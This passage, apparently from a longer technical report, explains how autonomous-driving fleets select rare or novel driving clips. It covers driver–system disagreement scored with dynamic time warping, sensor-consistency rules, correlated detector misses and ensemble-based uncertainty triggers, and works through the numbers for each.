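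A large fleet can make up for a low capture rate, as long as the trigger sometimes catches the target condition. Suppose a condition occurs in one window in ten million, or about 158 times a day in this fleet. A trigger that captures only 5% of those occurrences still collects about 240 clips a month.

Elluswamy also said that Tesla uses the same collection methods to build its evaluation sets, because random samples from the fleet are mostly dull highway driving. These sets still need some windows from random baseline recording, because triggered recordings don't include the events that the triggers missed.

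His June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, added little about method. He said there are many ways to get interesting data and that he didn't want to bore the audience with the details.

### Measuring the gap between driver and system

Gao, Yu and colleagues at Jilin University in China have published a disagreement trigger in enough detail to examine. In *Data Filtering Method for Intelligent Vehicle Shared Autonomy* (*Sensors*, 2022), they ran an automated driving system in the background while a person drove. Their trigger compared the driver's speed and steering-wheel angle over the last ten seconds with the values the system would have commanded.

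The system plans several commands ahead, but the researchers used only the next command at each moment. The later commands depend on predictions about a drive that the system isn't controlling, and nobody knows what the driver plans to do. The researchers joined the next commands from each moment into a sequence that they could compare with the driver's actions.

Comparing the two sequences moment by moment exaggerates small differences in timing. Suppose both slow from 10 to 6 metres per second, but the driver starts a second later. Over four seconds the system's speeds are 10, 8, 6, 6 and the driver's are 10, 10, 8, 6. The squared differences are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 8, even though the manoeuvre was the same.

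Dynamic time warping removes this penalty by letting one point match several points in the other sequence. It begins with a table of the squared difference between every driver speed and every system speed:

| Driver's speed | System: 10 | System: 8 | System: 6 | System: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0** | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | **0** | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | **0** | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | **0** | **0** |

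The algorithm then looks for the path through the table whose cells have the smallest sum. The path starts at the top left, where both sequences start, and ends at the bottom right, where both end. It moves one cell at a time, right, down or diagonally, and never goes back in time. To find it, the algorithm fills in a running total for each cell, adding the cell's own value to the smallest total among the cells from which the path could have arrived. The total at the bottom right is the warping cost. Here the path with the smallest sum runs through the bold cells, and the warping cost is 0.

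If the driver holds 10 metres per second without slowing, every row of the table is 0, 4, 16, 16. Any path must pass through all four columns, so the lowest possible total is 36. Stretching can compensate for a difference in timing, but not for a difference in what the driver and the system did.

Some delays should not be ignored. At 14 metres per second, a system that brakes one second after the driver travels 14 metres further before it begins to slow. The trigger can catch this delay only while the ten-second window includes the driver's braking but not yet the system's. Once the window includes both, the measured disagreement falls back towards zero.

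### Setting the threshold

The trigger fires when the warping cost exceeds a threshold, with separate thresholds for speed and steering. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at the mean of the costs in their tests plus one standard deviation, a measure of their spread. They chose this level because they assumed that the costs follow a normal distribution, in which about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. They also assumed, from experience and the state of the industry, that the system handles about 15% of situations badly.

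So the threshold makes the trigger fire about as often as they expected the system to fail, but it doesn't ensure that the saved windows are the ones in which the system failed. That rate is also far too high for finding novel conditions. If one window in 10,000 is novel and the trigger saves 16% of all windows, at most about 0.06% of the saved windows can be novel, even if the trigger captures every novel one.

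A stricter threshold would help. On a bell curve, 2.3% of costs lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% more than three. Real costs may not follow the curve that far above the mean, because they are sums of squares and neighbouring moments in a drive resemble each other. A safer method would be to collect costs from ordinary driving and set the threshold at the value that only one window in 10,000 exceeds. A team would need 100,000 windows, or some 280 hours of driving, to get about ten above that value.

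### What the simulation and road tests found

Gao and colleagues recorded the driver and the automated system in simulation, then ran the trigger on the recordings. They tested speed with an adaptive cruise control program, which keeps a set distance behind the car ahead, and steering with a program that drives a car around a closed campus, through intersections and areas with many pedestrians. They compared their trigger with one that fires on the difference between the driver's and system's commands at a single instant. From plots of the commands over time, they judged that theirs was better at saving complete episodes in which driver and system acted differently or in opposite ways.

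On the road, the trigger ran in real time on the car's computer beside the cruise control program. The researchers again judged from plots that it picked out the right stretches. The study reports how much the trigger recorded in each of five test rounds. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Round | Duration (seconds) | Recorded (seconds) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 66.64 | 56% |
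| 2 | 106 | 43.60 | 41% |
| 3 | 439 | 43.92 | 10% |
| 4 | 357 | 27.76 | 8% |
| 5 | 404 | 34.40 | 9% |
| All | 1,426 | 216.32 | 15% |

They report that the trigger cut recording by 75% on average and recorded 8.6% less data than the single-instant trigger. That average gives the two short rounds as much weight as the long ones. Over the whole 24 minutes, the trigger discarded 85% of the data, which is almost exactly what the threshold would discard from any bell-shaped set of costs. The reduction therefore reflects where they set the threshold more than how well the trigger selects data. A car that produces 3,600 gigabytes an hour would still record nearly 900 after a 75% cut.

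Nobody marked which stretches showed the system failing, so the study has no false-trigger rate or capture rate. To ensure enough disagreement in the cruise control test, the driver switched driving styles at random while following another car. Many of the disagreements the trigger found were therefore differences in style, which a developer looking for novel conditions would discard.

### Harmless disagreement and shared mistakes

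Gao and colleagues treat the driver's behaviour as the correct answer unless it leads to an accident. Su objects that drivers in the same situation don't all act the same way. For example, a driver may coast towards a junction to save fuel while the model keeps applying the accelerator, and neither is wrong. The study of Tesla users reports similar cases from real takeovers, in which drivers changed the car's speed to fit the flow of traffic, closed the gap to the car in front, or overtook a slower vehicle.

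Fitting the threshold to ordinary driving removes part of this problem. Costs from normal trips already include the usual differences in style, so only an unusually large disagreement fires the trigger. Fitting a separate threshold for each driver works better. Say a calm driver's costs average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and a brisk driver's average 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The mean-plus-one rule sets their thresholds at 14 and 40, and the brisk driver no longer fills the store with clips of closing gaps.

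The drawback is a lower capture rate in the brisk driver's car. A system fault that produces a cost of 25 would fire the trigger in the calm driver's car but not in the brisk driver's. As with the motion limits that adapt to each car, habits count as normal, so a system that follows too closely on every trip raises the threshold that should catch it. No threshold can distinguish a rare but sensible choice, such as a sudden decision to take an exit, from a rare failure of the model.

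Sometimes the driver is wrong, like the many in the 100-Car study who had looked away from the road. If a distracted driver doesn't brake when the model in shadow mode would have, the trigger saves a dangerous event in which the model was right. Reviewers need to spot this before the clip reaches the training set, or the model will learn to copy the driver's mistake.

When driver and model make the same mistake, the warping cost is close to zero and any threshold misses it. For example, both may miss a child between two parked cars, and if the child stays on the pavement, the car's motion won't show the mistake. Su describes a more common version, in which the detector loses an object for a few frames and later software smooths over the gap, so the car drives just as a person would. Some companies look for this by saving the window when the detector's output and the smoothed track suddenly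 differ, although Su reports that this method takes a lot of labour.

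## When redundant sensors or models disagree: consistency rules and what they find

When a detector loses a car for a single frame, the error can show in its output even if it doesn't show in the driving, because a real car doesn't vanish and come back within a fifth of a second. A trigger can look for sets of outputs that cannot all be right, even without access to the right answer.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) gave such rules a general form. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means it found nothing wrong. The paper reports how often its rules were right, which Tesla did not do for the radar and camera trigger it described a year later.

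Four of the rules concern vehicles:

- The agreement rule counts lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps.
- The flicker rule fires when an object disappears and returns within a set time.
- The appear rule fires when an object shows up only briefly.
- The multibox rule fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, which usually means that the detector has reported one vehicle three times.

Each rule took 28 to 60 lines of code, including helper functions. For the flicker rule, the software gives every new box an identifier and keeps it while the box persists from frame to frame. The rule allows one change per object within the time limit, so a car that drives out of view doesn't set it off. A car that is present in frame 20, absent in 21 and back in 22 has changed twice, so the rule fires. It would also fire if the car had passed behind a signpost, which would be a false trigger.

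### How software matches two detections

The agreement rule has to decide whether a lidar box and a camera box show the same object. The lidar detector reports a three-dimensional box in metres and the camera detector a flat rectangle in pixels, so the software first converts one into the other:

1. It shifts and rotates the lidar box to the camera's viewpoint, using the measured offset and angle between the two sensors (their calibration).
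2. It projects the box's eight corners into the image. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead lands *f* × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels.
3. It draws the smallest rectangle that contains all eight points.
4. It divides the area that this rectangle shares with the camera's rectangle by the area that the two cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.
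5. It counts the two as a match if the ratio exceeds a tolerance.

Consider a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 20 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If we ignore the car's length, its projected box is 90 pixels wide and 75 tall, or 6,750 square pixels. If the camera detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels further right, the boxes share 80 × 75 = 6,000 square pixels and together cover 6,750 + 6,750 − 6,000 = 7,500, so the ratio of shared to total area is 0.8.

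The example code in Kang and colleagues' paper counts any overlap as a match. This tolerates small errors in position, but a lidar box twice the right size also passes.

### What the rules found

The researchers ran the agreement rule on nuScenes, a public collection of drives with matched lidar scans and camera images. Its two frames per second were too few for the flicker rule, so they tested that rule on night footage from a street camera. For each rule, they drew 50 flagged cases at random and checked them by hand. The share that contained a real model error was 98% for the agreement rule, 100% for multibox, 96% for flicker and 88% for appear.

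These yields are far higher than any motion threshold reached, but 98% means 49 cases out of 50, and a sample that small is compatible with a true yield of about 90%. The weakness of the camera detector matters more. It was trained on still photographs and scored 10.6 out of 100 on nuScenes in mean average precision, the standard measure of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. When a camera detector misses that many vehicles, an unmatched lidar box nearly always marks a real miss. The rule would have a lower yield with a better detector, which would make fewer errors while the calibration faults and stray boxes stayed the same. The paper reports no false-trigger rate or capture rate for the rule.

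In the street video, some of the errors that the rules found ranked at the 94th percentile of confidence among all the detector's boxes. A trigger that saves windows in which the model is unsure would skip these errors.

Kang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing frames to label, a comparison Tesla hasn't published. They retrained the street-camera detector in five rounds, adding 100 labelled frames each time. One method drew from frames that the rules had flagged, favouring whichever rule's firings had dropped most after the previous retraining. It reached a score of 62 with 40% fewer labels than either random choice or choosing the frames on which the model was least confident. They ran the experiment only twice and tested on footage from one other day from the same camera, so the 40% is a rough figure. Choosing from flagged frames also beat both alternatives on nuScenes.

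Lidar detections can also serve as training labels. When the researchers copied the lidar's boxes into the camera detector's training data, the detector's score on nuScenes rose from 10.6 to 14.1 without any human labelling.

The only measured capture rate comes from a side experiment on human labels. A labelling company had drawn 469 boxes on the street footage, and 32 had the wrong class. A rule that the same object must keep the same class from frame to frame caught four of the 32. The rule can't catch a labeller or a model that calls the same van a truck in every frame.

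Hand-written rules are also not very good at ranking what they flag. A follow-up paper, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022), used existing labelled data to learn which values of an object's features are usual, then ranked unusual ones first. This ranking had up to twice the precision of the earlier rules. A recorder like the Smart Black Box, which deletes its least valuable clips first, could use such a ranking.

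### CODA: mining unknown objects with lidar and camera

A mismatch between two trained detectors mostly finds model errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, adapted the idea to look for novel objects, such as a dog or a runaway tyre on the road. They searched ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities, in four steps:

1. Remove the ground from the lidar scan and group the remaining points into clusters by their geometry alone, without a trained model.
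2. Project each cluster into the camera image and draw a box around it.
3. Drop boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings or trees, according to a network that labels every pixel.
4. Drop boxes that overlap an object that a camera detector recognises, such as a car or pedestrian.

The remaining objects are solid, near the vehicle, and of a kind the camera detector cannot classify. The search selected about 10% of the million scenes, and reviewers kept 1,057 of them, or 0.1% of the million. The yield was therefore about 1%, and the false-trigger rate about 10%. At a 10% rate, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars would record 36,000 clips a day. As an offline filter, the search saved people from reviewing 900,000 scenes, but a car could not use it as its only trigger.

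The finished dataset has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects. The team picked the other 443 scenes by hand from two smaller collections, KITTI and nuScenes. The best standard detector reached an average recall of only 12.8% on the dataset. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the common list, but most of these are cones and barriers. A fleet whose detector already detects cones would find fewer novel objects with the same search.

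The search had played no role in choosing the KITTI scenes, so Li and colleagues could use them to estimate how many objects it missed. At a required overlap of 0.5, the search found 45% of the large unusual objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones, compared with 8% and 7% for an ordinary camera detector. At a looser overlap of 0.3, the search found 64% and 40%.

The tolerance in the last step strongly affects how many scenes produce candidates. When the team dropped every box that touched a recognised object, the search found candidates in only 643 of the ONCE scenes, compared with 1,040 at a tolerance of 0.25. A dog standing partly in front of a parked car overlaps the car's box, so a rule that allows no overlap would discard the dog.

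### Where false triggers come from

Sensors often disagree because they differ in what they can detect. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same nuScenes frames and checked each against 187,544 human-labelled objects. Both detectors were much stronger than the camera model of 2020. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%.

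The 6,019 frames contain an average of 31 labelled objects each, so about ten objects in a typical frame were found by only one detector. A trigger that fired on any unmatched object would save almost every window in city traffic. Nearly all of these windows would contain a real model error, but few would show anything novel. Most would show a distant pedestrian who returned only a few laser points.

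A trigger can allow for expected disagreements between sensors. Cao and colleagues found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected by the camera but not by lidar, compared with only 2.9% of trucks, because a cone returns few laser points and a truck returns many. Lidar also had a larger advantage behind the vehicle than in front, probably because the rear camera has a wider lens. The software could therefore ignore a cone that only the camera detects, but save the window when only the camera detects a truck 15 metres away.

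Calibration errors cause false triggers mainly at long range. If the camera turns by just under 0.6 degrees on its mount, everything in the image shifts by 10 pixels, as in the worked example. The camera box for the car at 20 metres still overlaps its lidar box by 0.8. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide at 60 metres is 10 pixels wide in the image, so the two boxes no longer overlap. Timing errors matter most for fast objects. If the lidar scan is a tenth of a second older than the image and an oncoming car is closing at 30 metres per second, the two sensors' positions for the car differ by 3 metres. Seen from above, two boxes 4.5 metres long then overlap by 0.2, below the 0.3 that Cao and colleagues require for a match.

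Comparing distances instead of boxes has similar problems. *RACF* (2026), which corrects a car's distance estimates, reports that direct conversion between lidar range and camera depth was unstable. It therefore uses lidar only to signal inconsistency, with two limits. Below the lower limit nothing changes, and above it the car relies increasingly on a repaired estimate. A recorder could use such a graded score to decide which clips to upload first.

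Weather can degrade a sensor for hours. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) catalogue the causes of sensor faults. Rain, fog and snow scatter a lidar's laser light and reduce its returns, drops on the lens hide parts of a camera's image, and reflections off nearby surfaces create false radar targets. Their free software adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data at four levels of severity. A team could apply it to recordings of ordinary drives and count how many false triggers different amounts of rain or misalignment produce before deploying any cars.

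Some of these clips are useful. In tests reported in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a tilted or displaced lidar was among the faults most likely to cause safety violations, while the same faults in a camera rarely caused them. A burst of mismatches from one car is a reason to send that car for repair.

Reviewers could sort the clips faster if they knew which sensor had failed. As an optional extension to its method, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from the last few frames and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differ greatly from the prediction and the radar data match it closely, the camera is probably at fault.

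### When both sources fail together

If both detectors miss an object, they agree that the road is empty, and no consistency rule fires.

Suppose two detectors each miss a given object with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss it with probability *p* × *p*. Two detectors that each miss 10% of objects would then together miss 1%. In practice, the misses are not fully independent, because some objects, such as a pedestrian in heavy rain, are hard for both to detect.

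The correlation ρ measures this link. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The chance of a joint miss is then *p*² plus the covariance of the two misses, which is ρ times the product of their standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

both miss = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive this formula in a simplified form for small *p*. Dividing by *p* gives the share of one detector's misses that the other one shares. The remaining misses are those that a disagreement trigger can capture:

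capture rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − ρ)

| Each detector misses | Correlation ρ | Both miss | Capture rate for one detector's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.31% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% |

Better detectors raise the trigger's capture rate only slightly. With a correlation of 0.6, cutting each detector's miss rate from 10% to 1% raises it from 36% to 40%.

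In Cao and colleagues' results from real sensors, the camera detector missed 53.6% of the labelled objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21% of objects, but they both missed 31.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between their misses. The table breaks this down by distance, with the two capture rates calculated from the researchers' counts.

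| Distance | Missed by both | Camera misses that lidar found | Lidar misses that the camera found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 5.2% | 72% | 67% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 54% | 36% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 43% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 24% | 6% |
| All | 31.2% | 42% | 22% |

Distance accounts for much of the correlation between the two sensors' misses, since far objects are hard for both to detect. The correlation falls to about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres, so the cross-check works best close to the car, where a miss is most dangerous. Some of these misses are detections in slightly the wrong place. A different pair of detectors would also give different percentages.

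Two networks that use the same sensor share more of their errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74, and changing the design or starting weights of one network hardly altered it. Training them on separate images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66. For the letters, where each network was wrong about 10% of the time, the formula gives a capture rate of roughly 26% with shared training images and 38% with separate ones. The true rates would be somewhat higher, since two networks can both be wrong and still give different answers. They also trained networks specifically to fail on different images, which brought the correlation down to zero but made each network less accurate. These were toy problems.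 A related signal, the spread among copies of one model, has been tested separately on driving data.

Physically different sensors can also fail from the same cause. In the 2025 fault-tolerance tests, strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became significantly more frequent. A recorder could add a trigger on light level, since a disagreement rule may not fire when both sensors fail together.

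A disagreement trigger also depends on how the software combines its sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that sensors which feed one combined picture of the world are redundant but not independent, and raises the case of mud on the front camera. It recommends separate channels, each able to drive the car alone. The trigger similarly needs separate outputs to compare, which a single network that fuses all the sensors doesn't provide. A car with such a network would have to run an extra detector for each sensor.

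For novel objects, the choice of which two detection methods to compare matters more than the number of sensors. Two detectors trained without examples of overturned lorries may both miss one, even if the first uses a camera and the second uses lidar. CODA's search avoids part of this problem because its lidar clustering is not trained, so it doesn't share the camera detector's training gaps.

### Consistency checks without a second sensor

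*TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for lidar detectors, notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production vehicles. Recent work has found other ways to check a model's output for consistency.

Geometry can provide a consistency rule. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) monitors a network that marks points on a runway, such as its corners, in a camera image. The points' true ground positions are known, so the software searches for the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all the marks. If the network puts one corner in the wrong place, no position and orientation fit them all, and the leftover error is large. Four corners give eight image coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two to check against.

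On ordinary images, the leftover error closely followed the distribution that theory predicts. A team could set the trigger's limit from that distribution if the match also holds for extreme values. The check reliably separated ordinary images from ones in which the researchers had moved the marks at the runway's far end. It would miss the error if a network marked all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because some aircraft position would fit those corners perfectly.

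Another consistency rule compares what a driving model says it will do with the path it outputs. Some newer models write a short explanation, such as "nudge left", before they output a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that use language models to judge whether the two match. With raw path coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5, a large commercial model, scored an F1 of 0.61. F1 combines yield and capture rate, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. When the researchers described the path relative to the lane instead, the score rose to 0.82, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 0.71.

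Most of the gain came from removing false positives on curved roads. In one example, the explanation was "nudge left" but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, because the road was bending right. The car did move left relative to its lane. A trigger without lane information would save clips like this on ordinary bends.

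## Predictive uncertainty: simulated driving failures, satellite images and data selection

A consistency rule needs two outputs that can contradict each other. When a car has only one output, such as a single predicted path for the vehicle ahead, its software can estimate the model's uncertainty and save the windows where it is high. This helps to find novel conditions only if the software can identify the cause of the uncertainty.

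A car waiting at a T-junction may turn left or right, and often nothing in the scene shows which. A model that assigns 50% to each turn is then correct, and training it on more recordings of T-junctions wouldn't reduce its uncertainty. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the scene. Fog and motion blur have a similar effect on a detector. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has trained on too few scenes like the present one, and it shrinks when developers add more.

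Only lack of data points to a novel condition. A trigger that also fires on noise would save the same T-junction every morning.

### How an ensemble separates noise from lack of data

A single output from one model doesn't show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it, so developers compare several outputs. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, typically from different random starting weights. The networks learn to give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but their answers tend to differ where data are scarce, because little constrains them there.

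Entropy turns this into a measurement. For a choice between two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the odds are even. The software averages the models' probabilities and takes the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. It then takes each model's own entropy and averages those, which gives the part due to noise. The remainder is due to lack of data:

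lack of data = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

The table works this through for three models that each give the probability of a left turn.

| Scene | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total | Noise | Lack of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar T-junction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar junction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Car with a flashing left lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

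The average probability is 0.5 at both junctions, so a trigger that used only the average would treat them alike. The last row could describe an ordinary car that is signalling, or a street sweeper whose warning lamp all three models misclassify as an indicator. The calculation gives zero for lack of data in both cases.

Dropout sampling is a substitute for an ensemble that stores one network in the car instead of three. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. For dropout sampling, they leave it on, run the same input several times with different units off each time, and put the outputs through the same formula used for the ensemble. The car still has to do three runs.

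Estimating entropy for predicted paths takes an extra step, because a path isn't a choice between two outcomes. Distelzweig and colleagues fit a mixture of bell curves to the end points that each model predicts, draw random points from the mixtures and estimate the entropies from those. They warn that the ensemble may need too much memory and computation for real-time use, and suggest training one small network to imitate it, or varying only the last layer. This is less of a problem for a recorder than for a path planner, because a recorder decides once per ten-second window and could run the extra models on a few frames in each.

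### Prediction errors and altered scenes

Distelzweig and colleagues tested these measures on nuScenes with three published prediction models. The ensemble that performed best overall had one network of each design. The researchers checked how well each kind of uncertainty tracked prediction error, which they measured as the average distance between the true path and the closest of five predicted paths.

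For the mixed ensemble, total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.38 with the error, compared with 0.36 for uncertainty from noise and 0.28 for uncertainty from lack of data. For the single models, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.27. None of these is strong, and even the highest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the error. The correlation also depends on the formula used to measure uncertainty. With the same ensemble, an earlier measure, based on how much the models differ in the probability they give to a path, had a correlation of only 0.06.

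Uncertainty from noise therefore predicted error better than uncertainty from lack of data. This is unsurprising, because a prediction at a T-junction is often wrong however many T-junctions the model has seen.

The order changed when the researchers made the scenes unfamiliar. They reversed or shuffled the recorded movements of the vehicle whose path the model had to predict, blanked out half the history of every vehicle, or deleted three quarters of the lanes. For each change except blanking, the median lack-of-data score was higher than the scores of three quarters of the original scenes. For the blanked scenes, it was higher only than the original median. Noise and total uncertainty also rose, but the lack-of-data score best separated the altered scenes from the originals. This is the main evidence here for using the lack-of-data measure to find novel scenes.

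It falls well short of what a recorder needs. If the limit were set so that a quarter of ordinary scenes exceeded it, the trigger would catch somewhat more than half of the altered ones. If one window in 10,000 is novel, about 0.02% of the saved windows would then be novel, twice the share from random saving. The medians and quartiles aren't enough to work out how many altered scenes would exceed a limit strict enough for a false-trigger rate of 0.01%. The alterations also imitate sensor faults, and a flock of birds or a runaway tyre may affect the models quite differently.

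Mixing designs helped more here than expected from Gottschalk and colleagues' toy experiments, where changing the design of one network hardly altered the overlap in errors. This may be because the three prediction models differ a good deal in how they represent lanes and paths.

### Confident errors and ambiguous scenes

An uncertainty trigger misses an unfamiliar input when the model or ensemble is confident and wrong about it. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) give an example in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained two programs, a single network and an ensemble of ten, to drive a 16-metre truck on a simulated one-way highway where the other vehicles had target speeds of 15 to 35 metres per second. Each network scored every possible action, such as braking or changing lanes, by predicting how well the drive would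 go afterwards.

They then put a stopped vehicle in the truck's lane, a situation neither program had been trained on. With the single network driving, the truck kept its speed, braked too late and crashed, and nothing in the network's output could have served as a warning.

The ensemble's average score, too, favoured keeping speed at first, but the software also divided the standard deviation of the ten scores by their mean. With three networks, scores of 9.9, 10 and 10.1 would give a ratio of about 0.008, and scores of 7, 10 and 13 about 0.24. In familiar test drives, the ratio for the chosen action settled near 0.01 and varied little, so Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. As soon as the stopped vehicle came within the sensors' 200-metre range, the ratio passed the limit and the truck braked in time. In scenes with oncoming traffic, the ratio was above 0.2.

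A milder case came much closer to the limit. When a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second, the ratio for moving into its path was just over 0.025. The truck instead braked gently in its own lane, which had a ratio of about 0.015. A recorder should check the action that the ensemble would have preferred without the safety limit, because one that checked only the action the truck took would have saved nothing here.

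Hoel and colleagues also guarded against false agreement among the ten networks. They attached a second, random network to each one, kept its weights fixed, and included its output in the score. Training corrects for these random outputs where there are data, but elsewhere they make the ten scores differ. Without something like this, networks trained on the same data can be wrong in the same way, as the three models were about the street sweeper.

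Some errors come with no uncertainty estimate. If a detector misses a tyre on the road, it draws no box, so the software has no confidence score to check. Even when a detector does draw a box, it can be confident and wrong, as with the street-camera errors that Kang and colleagues found at the 94th percentile of confidence.

The typical false trigger is a familiar scene that is blurred or ambiguous. Subtracting the noise should remove these triggers, but the estimate is rough with only three models, and noise can't be cleanly separated from lack of data. For example, heavy blur can be unfamiliar if the training images were all sharp. Developers can reduce these false triggers by including wet lenses and night drives in the training data, which also improves the model.

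### SelfOracle: predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often such a signal warns of an actual failure. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitors networks that keep a car in its lane. It relies on a separate network, an autoencoder, and takes nothing from the driving network. The autoencoder compresses each camera image into a short code and redraws the image from that code. If trained on ordinary driving, it redraws ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and redrawn images averaged over all pixels, stands in for uncertainty, though it is closer to the distance-based novelty scores that compare an input with the training data.

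Stocco and Calzana set the alarm threshold without any examples of failure:

1. They drove laps in good conditions and computed the error for every image.
2. They fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that has no values below zero, to those errors.
3. They chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and read off the error that only this share of the curve exceeds.
4. While the car drove, they compared the average error over the last few images with that threshold, so that one odd frame couldn't set off the alarm.

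In their example, the fitted curve has a mean error of about 0.038. The threshold is roughly 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

The test used three driving networks on three simulated tracks, with one run in normal conditions and seven with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination. The weather intensified and faded over 60 seconds. Collisions and driving off the road counted as failures. An alarm counted only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table gives the results for the variational autoencoder, which caught the most failures at the 5% setting. Yield is the share of alarms raised under altered conditions that preceded a failure.

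| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table gives 4.6%. With the stricter threshold, the tool caught only 56% of failures. Another variant, which predicted each image from the ones before it, raised no false alarms in normal conditions but caught only 10% of failures.

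The yields look fairly high because failures were common, making up about 6% of the test windows. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per three-second window would produce 2,400 useless clips a day. If the trigger caught 56% of the fleet's 36 novel windows, the yield would be about 0.8%.

Some of these false alarms, though, would be useful to a developer who wants to record novel conditions. Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm as false whenever no failure followed, even if the car was driving through snow, which was absent from its training data. The 11.9% therefore overstates the false-trigger rate for this purpose, and the error rate in normal conditions is a fairer figure.

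Warning time depends heavily on how conditions worsen in a test. SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when the researchers required the alarm six seconds before the failure, but they caution that this may be partly due to the tracks, where conditions worsened smoothly. A child running out from between parked cars would give almost no warning, unlike snow that thickens over half a minute. The recorder must also run longer after an early alarm. If the trigger fires six seconds before a crash and the car records for only five seconds afterwards, the clip won't include the crash.

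Grewal, Tonella and Stocco later tested ensembles and dropout sampling in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), computing the uncertainty scores while a car drove in simulation. Ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with a fairly small number of networks. The researchers consider ensembles of that size light enough for real-time use.

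That is a better result than SelfOracle's, but a test without false alarms doesn't establish a rate of zero. If *n* independent trials produce no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To show that a trigger fires on fewer than one ordinary window in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 ordinary windows without a false trigger, or 83 hours of driving. Those hours would have to include a variety of ordinary conditions, because repeated laps of the same track are far from independent.

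### Choosing satellite images to label over a mission

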